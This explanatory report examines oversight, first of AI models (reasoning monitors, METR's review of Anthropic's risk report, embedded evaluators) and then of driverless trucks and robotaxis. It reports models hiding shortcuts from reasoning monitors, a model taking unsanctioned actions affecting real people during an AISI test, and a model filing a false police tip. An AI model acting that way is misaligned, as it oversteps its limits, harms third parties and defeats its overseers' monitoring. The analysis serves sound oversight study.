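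If a monitor relies only on a model's reasoning and flags every shortcut mentioned there, the number of alarms can exaggerate how much the model has improved. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts a week before the penalty and mentioned 900 of them, and afterwards takes 600 and mentions 360. Alarms have fallen by 60 percent but shortcuts by only 40 percent. The monitor now misses 240 shortcuts a week instead of 100, and its detection rate has dropped from 90 to 60 percent. To notice the problem, an operator would have to find shortcuts another way, for example by inspecting the finished work in a sample of sessions, and count how many the reasoning had mentioned.

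A developer can avoid this by never penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. That preserves a useful signal, but the developer must tolerate some ugly text, and the reasoning may still be incomplete. Anthropic may have weakened the signal in its own models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 account of the risks from its models, lists considerable grading pressure on Claude's reasoning among its topics.

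### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's Risk Report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue something other than what their developers intend, was low. On 20 October, METR published a review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which included examples the public could not read. They could not search logs or try the monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but made no redactions. After the company's comments, METR only reworded passages, clarified points and changed some details of method.

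METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it called Anthropic's argument "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring and had no way to find out.

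METR still thought the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is not very dangerous, even if monitors miss its attempts.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on limited capability, since its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but it gives more weight to other claims. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, and it expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" for the unnoticed, pervasive kind. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated this risk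 "very low" in its previous report, so it has become less optimistic.

The disagreement matters because an argument that relies on models' limited capability no longer holds once they become more capable. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Monitoring that was good enough for the July models because they could do little harm may not be good enough for their successors.

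### Who should do the checking

The developer is in the best position to run a monitor. It can see the agent's actions, reasoning and activations, it can block a command within a fraction of a second, and it doesn't have to share users' conversations with anyone else. But it has reasons to judge its own product favorably, and its monitors can fail unnoticed. According to the August report, a gap in a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) connected with chemical and biological weapons lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. Mowshowitz also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

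In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out that developers often build monitors from their own models. A monitor and an agent with similar training may make similar mistakes, much as the camera-based monitor for TaxiNet, the aircraft-steering network, shared some of the network's blind spots. The paper proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of the models and would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. To support a claim of 95 percent detection with 95 percent confidence, evaluators would need to stage 59 independent incidents and the monitors would have to detect them all. The staged incidents would also have to resemble real ones, which is harder to show.

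Invited reviewers like METR have expertise and fewer reasons to flatter the product. Even preparing for their review can help, as it led Anthropic to discover the fourth break-in. Their access is also improving. According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

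The company could still redact confidential information. In the November assessment, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, so outsiders know that important evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

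Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's word is not enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last objection is the strongest. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's methods, which is some evidence of independence, but it cannot make the company fix a monitor.

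The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the draft as one of three proposals, none of them law, that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give developers their own reason to look for false tips.

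Resident officials would have access without needing a company's invitation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, appears to have been hampered by lacking such a right. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, complaining about reports that Anthropic had not given the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Resident officials might also read evidence which a company stops a reviewer from publishing.

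Government evaluators can cause accidents too. In an AISI test of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, a standard practice it has since changed, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. A resident evaluator would also need scarce skills, could grow too friendly with the company, and would answer to a government that may want powerful models for its own purposes. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the pace METR reports.

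Only the developer can stop an action in time, so it should run the live monitors. Outsiders can test whether those monitors work, and officials have the best claim to do so where a failure could hurt people who never agreed to the developer's terms.

### Matching the monitor to the action

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that closely monitoring every action can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people with alarms. The organisation, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, proposes matching the monitoring to the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has, such as whether it has lasting memory or can choose its own tools. Drafting a biography for a website needs little monitoring, while transferring money or deleting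 records needs a check before the action happens.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 are irreversible, and a monitor wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless actions. If the monitor checks every action before it runs, it will wrongly interrupt the agent about ten times a day. If it checks only the 20 irreversible ones, it will do so about once every five days, and a slower review can cover the rest overnight.

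Under this scheme, the Philadelphia tip would have needed a check in advance, because Partnership on AI counts sending a communication as irreversible and a statement to the police about a killing has high stakes. A rule requiring approval before the model submitted any form would have stopped it without anyone having to judge the model's motives. However, someone has to classify the actions correctly, and filling in a form on a random web page probably looked harmless to whoever wrote the model's instructions.

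Whether an action can be reversed also depends on how quickly the operator notices it. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can recover a deleted file only if it notices the deletion within that time. With a detection delay of 72 days, as in Philadelphia, the company would have to treat such a deletion as irreversible and check it in advance.

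## Inspecting driverless trucks in North America

Officials in the United States and Canada can direct a commercial truck into a weigh station, or stop it at the roadside, and inspect it there without the operator's permission, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to examine Anthropic's monitors. Many officials follow procedures written by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), a non-profit body of safety officials and industry representatives, and these procedures assume that someone is in the cab.

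### An inspection that needs a driver

The fullest ordinary inspection, called Level I, covers the driver as well as the truck. According to CVSA's *Roadside Inspection Operational Policies* (2024), the inspector looks at the driver's licence, medical certificate and working hours, checks for alcohol and drugs, and then examines the brakes, steering, suspension, tyres, lights, couplings and cargo fastenings. A truck with no defects in the critical items can get a decal valid for up to three months, during which it is usually not inspected again.

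Inspectors rely on the driver's help during a truck inspection. To test an air brake, an inspector typically marks a rod beside the wheel, asks the driver to press the pedal, and measures how far the rod moves. The inspector does much of this lying under the truck and relies on the driver to keep it still. The driver also finds the papers and answers questions about the load. An early article, Heavy Duty Trucking's *CVSA Ponders Driverless Truck Enforcement*, raised the question of whether an inspector should crawl under a vehicle while dealing with its automated driving system (ADS). A Level V inspection covers only the vehicle and needs no driver, but it does not solve the problem because the inspector still needs access to the cab, according to CVSA's *CAV & TRUCKING* (2023).

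Half of the Level I inspection is also meaningless for a driverless truck. The licence, hours and alcohol checks are meant to establish whether the driver is fit to drive. Here the ADS does the driving, and nothing in Level I tests its fitness.

A working group that CVSA set up in September 2018 considered eight options. For trucks that still need a driver, the group proposed keeping the existing inspection and adding a check of a dashboard light that shows whether the automation is working. For trucks that can drive themselves without a human ready to take over, it chose to move most inspections from the roadside to the depot. This had precedents, as trucks carrying certain radioactive materials must already leave without defects, and officials prefer to inspect coaches at the start or end of a journey.

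### From the depot to the weigh station

CVSA's board approved the Enhanced Commercial Motor Vehicle Inspection Program in September 2022. In May 2025 it added Operational Policy 20, which sets out when a truck may pass a weigh station. Slides by CVSA (2025) describe the process, and earlier CVSA documents fill in the training:

1. The carrier, meaning the company that operates the truck, sends staff on a 40-hour CVSA course. They need 85 percent in the exam. To stay certified, they must carry out 32 inspections a year and pass an annual refresher test.
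2. Before departure, a certified inspector examines the tractor, the trailer and the cargo fastenings. The carrier must repair every defect before the truck leaves.
3. The inspector uploads the results and the truck's weight to a shared database before the truck enters a public road.
4. Near a weigh station, the truck sends a message that its ADS is engaged. The station's screening system then retrieves the inspection record and shows it to the officers.
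5. If the record is less than 24 hours old, the truck may drive past.
6. Within those 24 hours, a certified inspector must examine the truck again, for example at a fuel stop or freight terminal. This starts a new 24-hour period.

The 24-hour validity period starts when the inspector uploads the result. If an inspector finishes at six in the morning and uploads the result at noon, the inspection will be 30 hours old when it expires. The database also records when the inspector examined the tractor and the trailer, so an official who checked those times could notice the gap.

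Officers may still stop a driverless truck if they see an imminent hazard, a traffic offence, or a breach of the size and weight limits. They then carry out a special inspection, normally of one item, while someone from the carrier supplies the documents. The plan CVSA described in 2022 was narrower, with officers inspecting a truck on the road only if they saw an imminent hazard or were investigating a crash.

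Police also check the carriers' work. State agencies choose trucks at random for inspection at the depot, where officers examine and weigh them. Some weigh stations have sensors in the road that weigh a truck as it drives over them, and officers can compare the reading with the weight the carrier uploaded. A difference is not in itself an offence, but carriers know that officers may check. Weight is the only item in the uploaded record that the policy has a roadside instrument measure as the truck passes. For the other items, officers must rely on the carrier's report or inspect the truck at the depot.

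### Kodiak's trial in Texas

Kodiak, a driverless truck developer, began using the enhanced inspection in April 2023 on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Since then, Texas has been testing the electronic message and letting trucks that meet the requirements bypass its weigh stations, according to Trucking Dive.

FleetOwner's *CVSA and Kodiak remove autonomous trucking's inspection hurdle* gives results Kodiak published about a year and a half later. Inspectors had examined more than 1,000 tractors and trailers and found more than 525 defects, 95 percent of them on trailers. Kodiak mostly pulls its customers' trailers, so each load tends to arrive on a trailer that has never had an enhanced inspection. In a smaller set of about 160 inspections of customers' trailers, inspectors found 137 defects, 46 percent of them in the tyres.

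Thirty percent of the partners' trailers failed the ordinary check that drivers do, and more than 40 percent failed the enhanced one. If every trailer that failed the ordinary check would also have failed the enhanced one, roughly a quarter of those that failed the enhanced inspection would have passed the ordinary one. Some of that difference comes from better-trained inspectors, as Kodiak believes, and some must come from the stricter standard, because the enhanced inspection fails a trailer for any defect, however small. The trial gives no detection rate because nobody is reported to have reinspected the same vehicles to count missed defects.

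An enhanced inspection of a tractor and trailer took 38 minutes on average, compared with 15 to 20 for a driver's check. CVSA had 20 certified inspectors after its first course in February 2023, 49 in May 2024 and 68 in June 2025. An inspector who did nothing else could examine about 12 trucks in an eight-hour shift. If all 68 worked five days a week, they could inspect an average of nearly 600 trucks a day. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026) reports that Kodiak now has an agreement for 75 trucks. Inspecting each of them once a day would take almost 48 hours of work, or six full shifts. That is manageable, but a national fleet of many thousands would need far more inspectors than CVSA had certified by mid-2025.

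In September 2026 Kodiak and PrePass, a company whose service lets approved trucks bypass weigh stations, announced that they were connecting Kodiak's inspection records to PrePass's system, starting in Texas and Louisiana. Heavy Duty Trucking's *PrePass, Kodiak Connect Driverless Trucks to Roadside Enforcement* (2026) explains that officers can verify the record, let the truck pass or send it further instructions. A week later, Kodiak's trucks on the Dallas–Houston route still carried a safety observer, whom the company planned to remove by the end of 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that the observers were not having to take control. At the end of October the driverless launch had not yet happened.

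### What officers learn about the driving system

Under the 2022 plan, each truck, while moving, was to report to officers that it had passed its inspection, that its ADS "as a whole" was functioning, and that it was within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for. A research brief from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which studied the programme with CVSA's help, describes a message with a pass or fail for the ADS and a statement about the ODD. As late as October 2024, diagrams in CVSA's *Enhanced Inspection Program for ADS vehicles* (2024) showed police verifying "ADS Health".

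The 2025 slides on Policy 20 contain neither the pass or fail nor the ODD statement. They give three possibilities:

| What the truck sends | What the weigh station does |
|---|---|
| ADS engaged | Retrieves the enhanced inspection and shows it to officers |
| ADS not engaged | Treats the truck like any other truck with a human driver |
| Nothing | Assumes a human driver and does the same |

The accounts of the PrePass link from September 2026 mention inspection information but not the health of the ADS. So, based on the published descriptions, the current message indicates to an officer that the ADS is switched on and that a certified person examined the truck within the past day. The Transportation Research Board's November 2022 webinar, *Enabling Automated Truck Inspection for Safety*, listed live data from the truck's sensors as a future capability, but the 2025 policy slides do not include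 it.

An "engaged" status is weak evidence that a truck is fit to drive. A truck with a misaligned sensor or a bad software update would send the same message as one without such faults, as long as its ADS was running.

The old pass-or-fail result might not have added much, however. It would presumably have come from the truck's own self-tests, which can be wrong in both directions, as Pony.ai found in Fremont. And a truck that detects that its ADS has failed should already be pulling over, so an officer at a weigh station would seldom see a "fail". The ODD statement is the greater loss, because an officer can check it without access to the truck's software. In thick fog, for example, an officer can tell that a truck should not be on the road if it reports that it may drive only in clear weather.

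A broken transmitter on a driverless truck also causes a problem, because the station treats the truck as one with a driver. Under its normal screening, the station may order the truck in for an inspection that assumes a driver is present. This is still better than letting the truck through automatically, but officers would need another way to recognise that it is driverless.

### Finding a bad sensor or a bad update

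The enhanced inspection standard has ten sections on the vehicle and one on securing cargo, and it grew out of the inspection of brakes, tyres and lights. Those parts matter on any truck, including one driven by an ADS, which cannot stop safely with bad brakes. Inspectors sometimes check the sensors too, and a photograph in the Virginia Tech brief shows a certified inspector doing so on a Kodiak truck. But the brief lists as unsettled both how to inspect ADS software and hardware and how such inspections would affect manufacturers' trade secrets.

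The Texas figures reveal little about how well the inspection finds faults in the automated driving system (ADS). Of the 525 defects, 95 percent were in ordinary trailers, which contain no part of the ADS. Only the other 26 or so could have involved the ADS, and they may all have been worn tyres and broken lamps.

An inspector can see a cracked or dirty lens, but a sensor that has shifted slightly in its mounting is harder to notice. If a forward-facing sensor points half a degree to one side, a car 100 metres ahead appears about 0.9 metres, or roughly a quarter of a lane, from its true position. For a target five metres away in a depot, the error is about four centimetres. To detect the misalignment, the carrier could park the truck at a marked spot, set up boards at measured positions and compare those positions with the sensor's readings. This check would take a few minutes and would not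 require the developer to reveal any code.

Comparing the installed software files with the released version catches a corrupted file or an update that failed halfway, but not a faulty release like Pony.ai's. The database fields in CVSA's slides include the licence plate, odometer reading and inspector's name, but not a software version, although the inspection checklist might include one.

To detect a faulty software release, a carrier could play recordings of past drives through the truck's computer at the depot. If the old software braked for a stalled car 120 metres away and the new version does not brake until 60 metres, someone should find out why before the truck leaves. A difference is not always a fault, and recordings from last summer will not reveal a fault that appears only in snow. Still, a replay would test the system that has replaced the driver, and it could run while the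 inspector checks the brakes.

### How far a truck travels with a fault

A driverless truck can work much longer hours than a person. At 20 hours a day and 50 miles per hour, it covers 1,000 miles between daily inspections. Even if inspectors never miss a fault, one that begins at a random moment will go undetected for 500 miles on average and 1,000 at worst. A human driver who checks the truck every morning and drives for ten hours at the same speed covers 500 miles between checks, so the average is 250. The 24-hour rule allows a driverless truck to travel about twice as far between inspections, while a limit in miles would set the same maximum distance for both.

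Inspectors do miss things. If each inspection has a chance *d* of finding the fault, the average distance before somebody finds it is

1,000/*d* − 500 miles.

| Chance that one inspection finds the fault | Average distance before detection |
|---|---|
| 100% | 500 miles |
| 50% | 1,500 miles |
| 10% | 9,500 miles |
| 1% | 99,500 miles |

A flat tyre probably belongs near the top of this table and a subtle sensor fault near the bottom, unless the inspector uses a test designed to find it. The formula also assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the fault appears only at motorway speed or when the computer is hot, a daily check on a parked truck will miss it every time.

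Some faults, such as a failure to recognise pedestrians, need an on-board monitor that reacts within seconds, because even the best inspection would catch them too late. Daily inspections suit slow wear and can also confirm that the on-board monitors still work. For example, an inspector could cover a camera and check whether this prevents the truck from starting.

### Carriers inspecting their own trucks

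The case for letting carriers inspect their own driverless trucks is that they would do it more often and to a stricter standard. A human-driven truck with a new decal may go three months without another full official inspection, whereas a driverless truck in the programme gets a full inspection from a trained person every day. A truck with a broken clearance lamp can still qualify for an ordinary decal, because the lamp is not a critical item, but the enhanced inspection would keep the truck in the depot until the lamp was repaired. The trucking industry's Technology & Maintenance Council (TMC, 2021) considers an enhanced inspection before the trip, with no stops along the way, the most logical framework.

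Carriers also have an interest in the result, because the inspector works for the company whose delivery will be late if the truck fails. Kodiak, which uses the inspection process, says it also helped develop it and chaired the industry task force that worked on it with CVSA. Such involvement is normal when a new technology needs a new procedure. A company whose truck crashed because of bad brakes would suffer for it, but an inspector under pressure at the end of a shift may not be thinking about that.

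Each inspection record includes the inspector's name and number, the time and the coordinates, which makes crude cheating risky. But the record can't show whether the inspector really got under the trailer. The random police inspections address this, and they can work without being frequent. Suppose a careless carrier sends out one truck in ten with a defect that an honest inspection would have caught. If police inspect 29 of its departing trucks, chosen at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with such a defect. Police can deter carelessness without catching every defective truck if the penalty is large enough, so the penalty matters as much as the number of inspections.

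Another objection is that the carrier knows when the inspection will happen. It could fit good tyres for the check and swap them afterwards, although a company that controls its own inspector would have little reason to. Predictable timing is a more serious weakness in official inspections, which are often predictable too. In November 2026, CVSA announced that its next 72-hour inspection drive would run from 11 to 13 May 2027 (Heavy Duty Trucking's *CVSA Sets 2027 International Roadcheck Dates* (2026)). The depot inspections are useful only if police arrive unannounced.

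Some officials sound more convinced by the programme than others. Captain Bart Teeter of the Texas Department of Public Safety said it could help to raise standards across the industry. In the 2022 webinar, Nick Doko, then acting head of the California Highway Patrol's commercial vehicle section, used a slide to point out that truck crash figures had been getting worse since 2010 and to ask, "So Let's Do Fewer Roadside Inspections?"

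### Do inspections prevent crashes?

Doko's question assumes that roadside inspections prevent crashes. This is plausible, since brake and tyre failures cause some crashes, but a rising number of crashes does not prove it, because traffic, speeds and drivers' phone use also affect the total. The published results of the Texas trial do not show whether inspections prevent crashes either, because they count defects rather than crashes, and repairing 500 small defects may prevent several crashes or none.

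Comparing the crash rates of inspected trucks and other trucks would be a misleading way to judge whether inspections improve safety. Officers try to pick out the trucks that most need inspecting, and the California Highway Patrol gives this as one purpose of its bypass system. Inspected trucks may therefore crash more often than the rest even if every inspection makes them safer. Daily carrier inspections could look more effective than they are, because companies that volunteer for a demanding programme may be more careful in general.

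A fair test would assign trucks to different inspection schedules at random, but it would have to be very large. Suppose trucks crash once per million miles and the better schedule prevents a tenth of those crashes. Each group would have to drive about 1.5 billion miles to give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A fleet of 75 trucks, each covering 1,000 miles a day, would take 54 years to drive that far. Regulators will probably have to decide on weaker evidence, such as how often police find serious defects on trucks that have just passed a carrier's own inspection. Random depot inspections could provide that figure within months if the agencies published their results.

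### California's weigh stations

California lifted its ban on heavy driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, but according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they must still stop at the Highway Patrol's weigh stations. This applies even to a driverless truck that a certified inspector passed that morning. A human-driven truck may be able to skip the stop, even if nobody but its driver has looked at it for weeks, because the Highway Patrol lets enrolled carriers with good safety records bypass open stations.

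This makes some sense because the technology is new, and a stop lets officers who do not work for the carrier check the tyres, listen for air leaks and look for loose sensors at a time the carrier did not choose. But the rule brings back CVSA's original problem, which is that somebody has to work the brakes while the inspector is under the truck. California can delay dealing with this because manufacturers must start testing with a safety driver on board. After that, the carrier will need to send a person to the station or give officers a safe way to immobilise the truck and apply its brakes remotely.

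An officer in California who stops a driverless truck can examine it more closely than one in Texas who watches it go by, but neither has a test for the automated driving system. It might be better to let trucks with a current inspection pass most of the time, but stop a small random share of them for a short set of sensor tests. This would keep roadside inspections unpredictable without delaying every truck.

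A driverless truck travelling from Texas to California will come under both approaches. CVSA's programme is voluntary, and its working group concluded years ago that federal standards for how an ADS drives were needed. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation's new strategy outlines plans for such standards, for driverless-truck regulations and for freight corridors that cross state lines. Until the standards exist, inspectors would have no federal rule on how well a truck must drive, even with full access to its computer.

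## Police notices and regulators' powers in California, Britain and the European Union

A police officer who stops a driverless car in a city has no inspection record to look up and no test for the software. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were running a drink-driving operation when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn. According to Particle News' *California police pull over driverless Waymo after illegal U-turn, exposing ticketing gap*, the car stopped for their lights and siren, and they spoke to a Waymo representative through its two-way link. They had no way to check the software for impairment, and they could not write a ticket because the form did not allow for a car without a driver.

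No US state appears to have given its police a roadside fitness test for driving software. A short test would reveal little. If a faulty car misreads one traffic light in 500, an officer who watches it pass ten lights has about a 2 percent chance of seeing a mistake. California has instead given officers ways to control and report a driverless car, and has given its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, more power to demand data and restrict a fleet.

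### What an officer can do at the roadside

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules adopted in April 2026, requires a light or similar indicator in the cabin that shows whether the automated driving system is engaged. A police officer can speak to the company's remote staff, who must be able to immobilise the car or have it move as the officer directs. In an emergency, officials can send the company a "geofencing" message that marks out an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

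These powers help to clear a road, but they don't enable the officer to determine whether the car is fit to drive. The remote employee may be able to see camera images and fault messages, but works for the company. If the employee says the car is working normally, the officer cannot verify it.

### The notice of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to its manufacturer. (A paper by the California State Assembly gives the starting date as January, but the regulation says July, as does a summary by the law firm Covington.) The process has these steps:

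1. The officer confirms that the ADS was engaged and records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate.
2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene.
3. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer has asked for priority review because the driving looked dangerous, the limit is 24 hours.
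4. If the officer saw the violation but did not stop the car, the officer must send copies to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.

The California State Assembly criticises the lack of a set penalty and says it is unclear what the DMV will do with a notice. It also objects that police need not send the DMV a copy and have no clear way to find out whether the company did. The last step partly addresses that objection, but only for cars that the officer did not stop. After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to report its own violation.

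A company that files late can lose its permit or have it restricted, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). That threat works only if the DMV learns of the police notice. The deadline also starts when the company receives the notice, and the company might not find one left in an empty car until the car returns to its depot. Requiring police to send the DMV a copy of every notice would solve both problems at little cost.

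The lack of a penalty is harder to fix. A human driver pays a fine and collects points that can lead to a suspended license. A fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, and a points limit designed for one person would not suit a fleet. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, which would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year more than 5,000 years. The DMV could instead count notices per million miles, since companies must now report their mileage. But that rate would depend partly on how many officers were watching, so a fleet in a heavily policed city could look worse than an equally good one elsewhere.

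California does not appear to have published a count of the notices issued in the first five months. The best-known enforcement action since July is a ban on Waymo's use of freeways, and it is unclear whether notices contributed to it.

### From a violation to its cause

An illegal U-turn may result from a dirty camera, a bad update or an outdated map, or the software may have permitted such turns since its release. Only the first two are clearly impairments, and an officer at the kerb cannot tell which cause is responsible. The DMV has a better chance because, after a notice, it can demand the status of the car's sensors, its steering and braking commands, recordings of the stop, and camera footage marked with the objects that the software was tracking.

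The DMV can also ask about a whole fleet. A preliminary information notice or a request for information may cover every incident of the same type, what the company did about them, and the software version in each car. The DMV can issue a preliminary notice based on a credible report from the public or a post on a public website, without waiting for police. A company that fails to respond risks suspension.

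The software version is probably the most useful item for finding a bad update. Suppose a fifth of a fleet's driving is done on a new version, but eight of ten notices concern cars running it. If the version made no difference, at least eight of ten notices would involve it only about once in 13,000 times. An officer who has only one notice can't see this pattern. The notice form does not have to include the version, so the DMV has to ask for it.

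### Reporting failures instead of disengagements

Companies testing in California used to report every disengagement, or each time the ADS switched off because it detected a failure or because safety required someone to take over. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. The reporting also created a dangerous incentive, because a company could improve its figures by telling test drivers to intervene less.

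The new rules replace disengagements with narrower events.

| Report | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the ADS from driving reliably | A malfunction in a car with no test driver |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a travel lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person, on the spot or remotely | A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on |
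| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Sudden braking on slower streets |

The narrower definition of a failure can make a problem easier to see. Suppose test drivers take over 1,000 times a month, ten of them because of a malfunction, and a bad update doubles the malfunctions. Total takeovers rise by 10 to 1,010, an increase well within the normal monthly variation of about 32. Malfunctions rise from 10 to 20, an increase of about three times their normal variation.

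But the company decides which takeovers count, so it could leave the ten extra ones out of its report by blaming them on nervous drivers. The rules do require it to report a failure even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.

The braking reports may be the most useful for detecting impairment. For each event, the company must state what kind of object the ADS thought it was braking for, and one permitted answer is "no recognized object". A rise in that answer after an update would suggest that the cars were braking for things that were not there. This is dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time. According to the California State Assembly, 58 percent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. However, only companies with testing permits have to file braking reports, so the DMV does not routinely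 get them for cars in commercial service.

Reports also arrive slowly, because companies file them monthly during testing and, under the December 2025 draft described in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, quarterly once in commercial service. The duty to report these events began 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August 2026 if counted from the day the rules were adopted. Crash reports follow the faster federal timetable, and the DMV now requires them from commercial services as well as companies that are testing.

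A commercial robotaxi that does something dangerous but keeps moving may not appear in any of these reports. If it drives into roadworks and out again without a crash, the company has no collision or immobilisation to report. A police notice may then be the DMV's only official record of the incident, so it is important that the DMV receives it.

### Banning a fleet from the freeway

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred the company from California's freeways. The ban covers both its commercial service and its driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including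 LA*, 2026).

Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Pony.ai. When cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet. The DMV can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours, or a person in the car. It can also bar driving in certain areas, on certain types of road or in certain weather.

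The DMV normally gives a company 15 days' written notice before a suspension or revocation. It can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely if operations continue until an investigation is complete. Waymo pointed out that the incidents near the Highway 101 site caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant but not decisive, since a regulator that waited for an injury would act too late. The DMV also found that cars kept entering construction zones after corrective action and earlier restrictions.

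The three cars that entered the closure should not count as three independent failures, because they presumably had the same software and similar maps, and the next car might well have followed them. Banning the cars from freeways suits such a fault better than shrinking the fleet, because halving the fleet would roughly halve the number of encounters with freeway roadworks but leave each encounter as dangerous as before.

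The ban leaves Waymo's cars on city streets, where they also encounter roadworks, but at lower speeds. It serves as a fallback for a whole fleet and is less drastic than shutting down the service. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. The ban was the company's second freeway halt in California in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

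To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data showing that it has fixed the problem. The regulation does not specify how many construction zones its cars must drive through correctly, so the DMV has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### 1,593 stops in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The California State Assembly reports that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive.

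Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. The cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. For example, if the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 30, 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes.

Almost none of the checks on a single car would have found this weakness, because it was in a service that the fleet shared. The sensors and computers could all pass their self-tests, and an inspector who showed one car a dark traffic light would have seen it send a request for help, get an answer and drive on. Comparing the car with others in the fleet would not have helped either, because they all behaved the same way.

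Waymo could have found the problem in advance by simulating hundreds of cars meeting dark traffic lights at the same time, sending the resulting requests to its remote staff and measuring the wait. This would test the whole service, and a regulator could ask to see the result before allowing a larger fleet. If the staff could not keep up, a smaller fleet would be the right restriction, because fewer cars would send fewer requests.

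A monitor that counts stops across the fleet would have detected the problem once it began. Suppose ten cars an hour normally stop for two minutes or more, independently of one another, and the alarm sounds when the count reaches 25 in an hour. It would go off by chance about once every two and a half years. If the 1,593 stops had been spread evenly over 24 hours, the count would have reached 25 in about 23 minutes. They were probably more concentrated, so the alarm would have sounded sooner.

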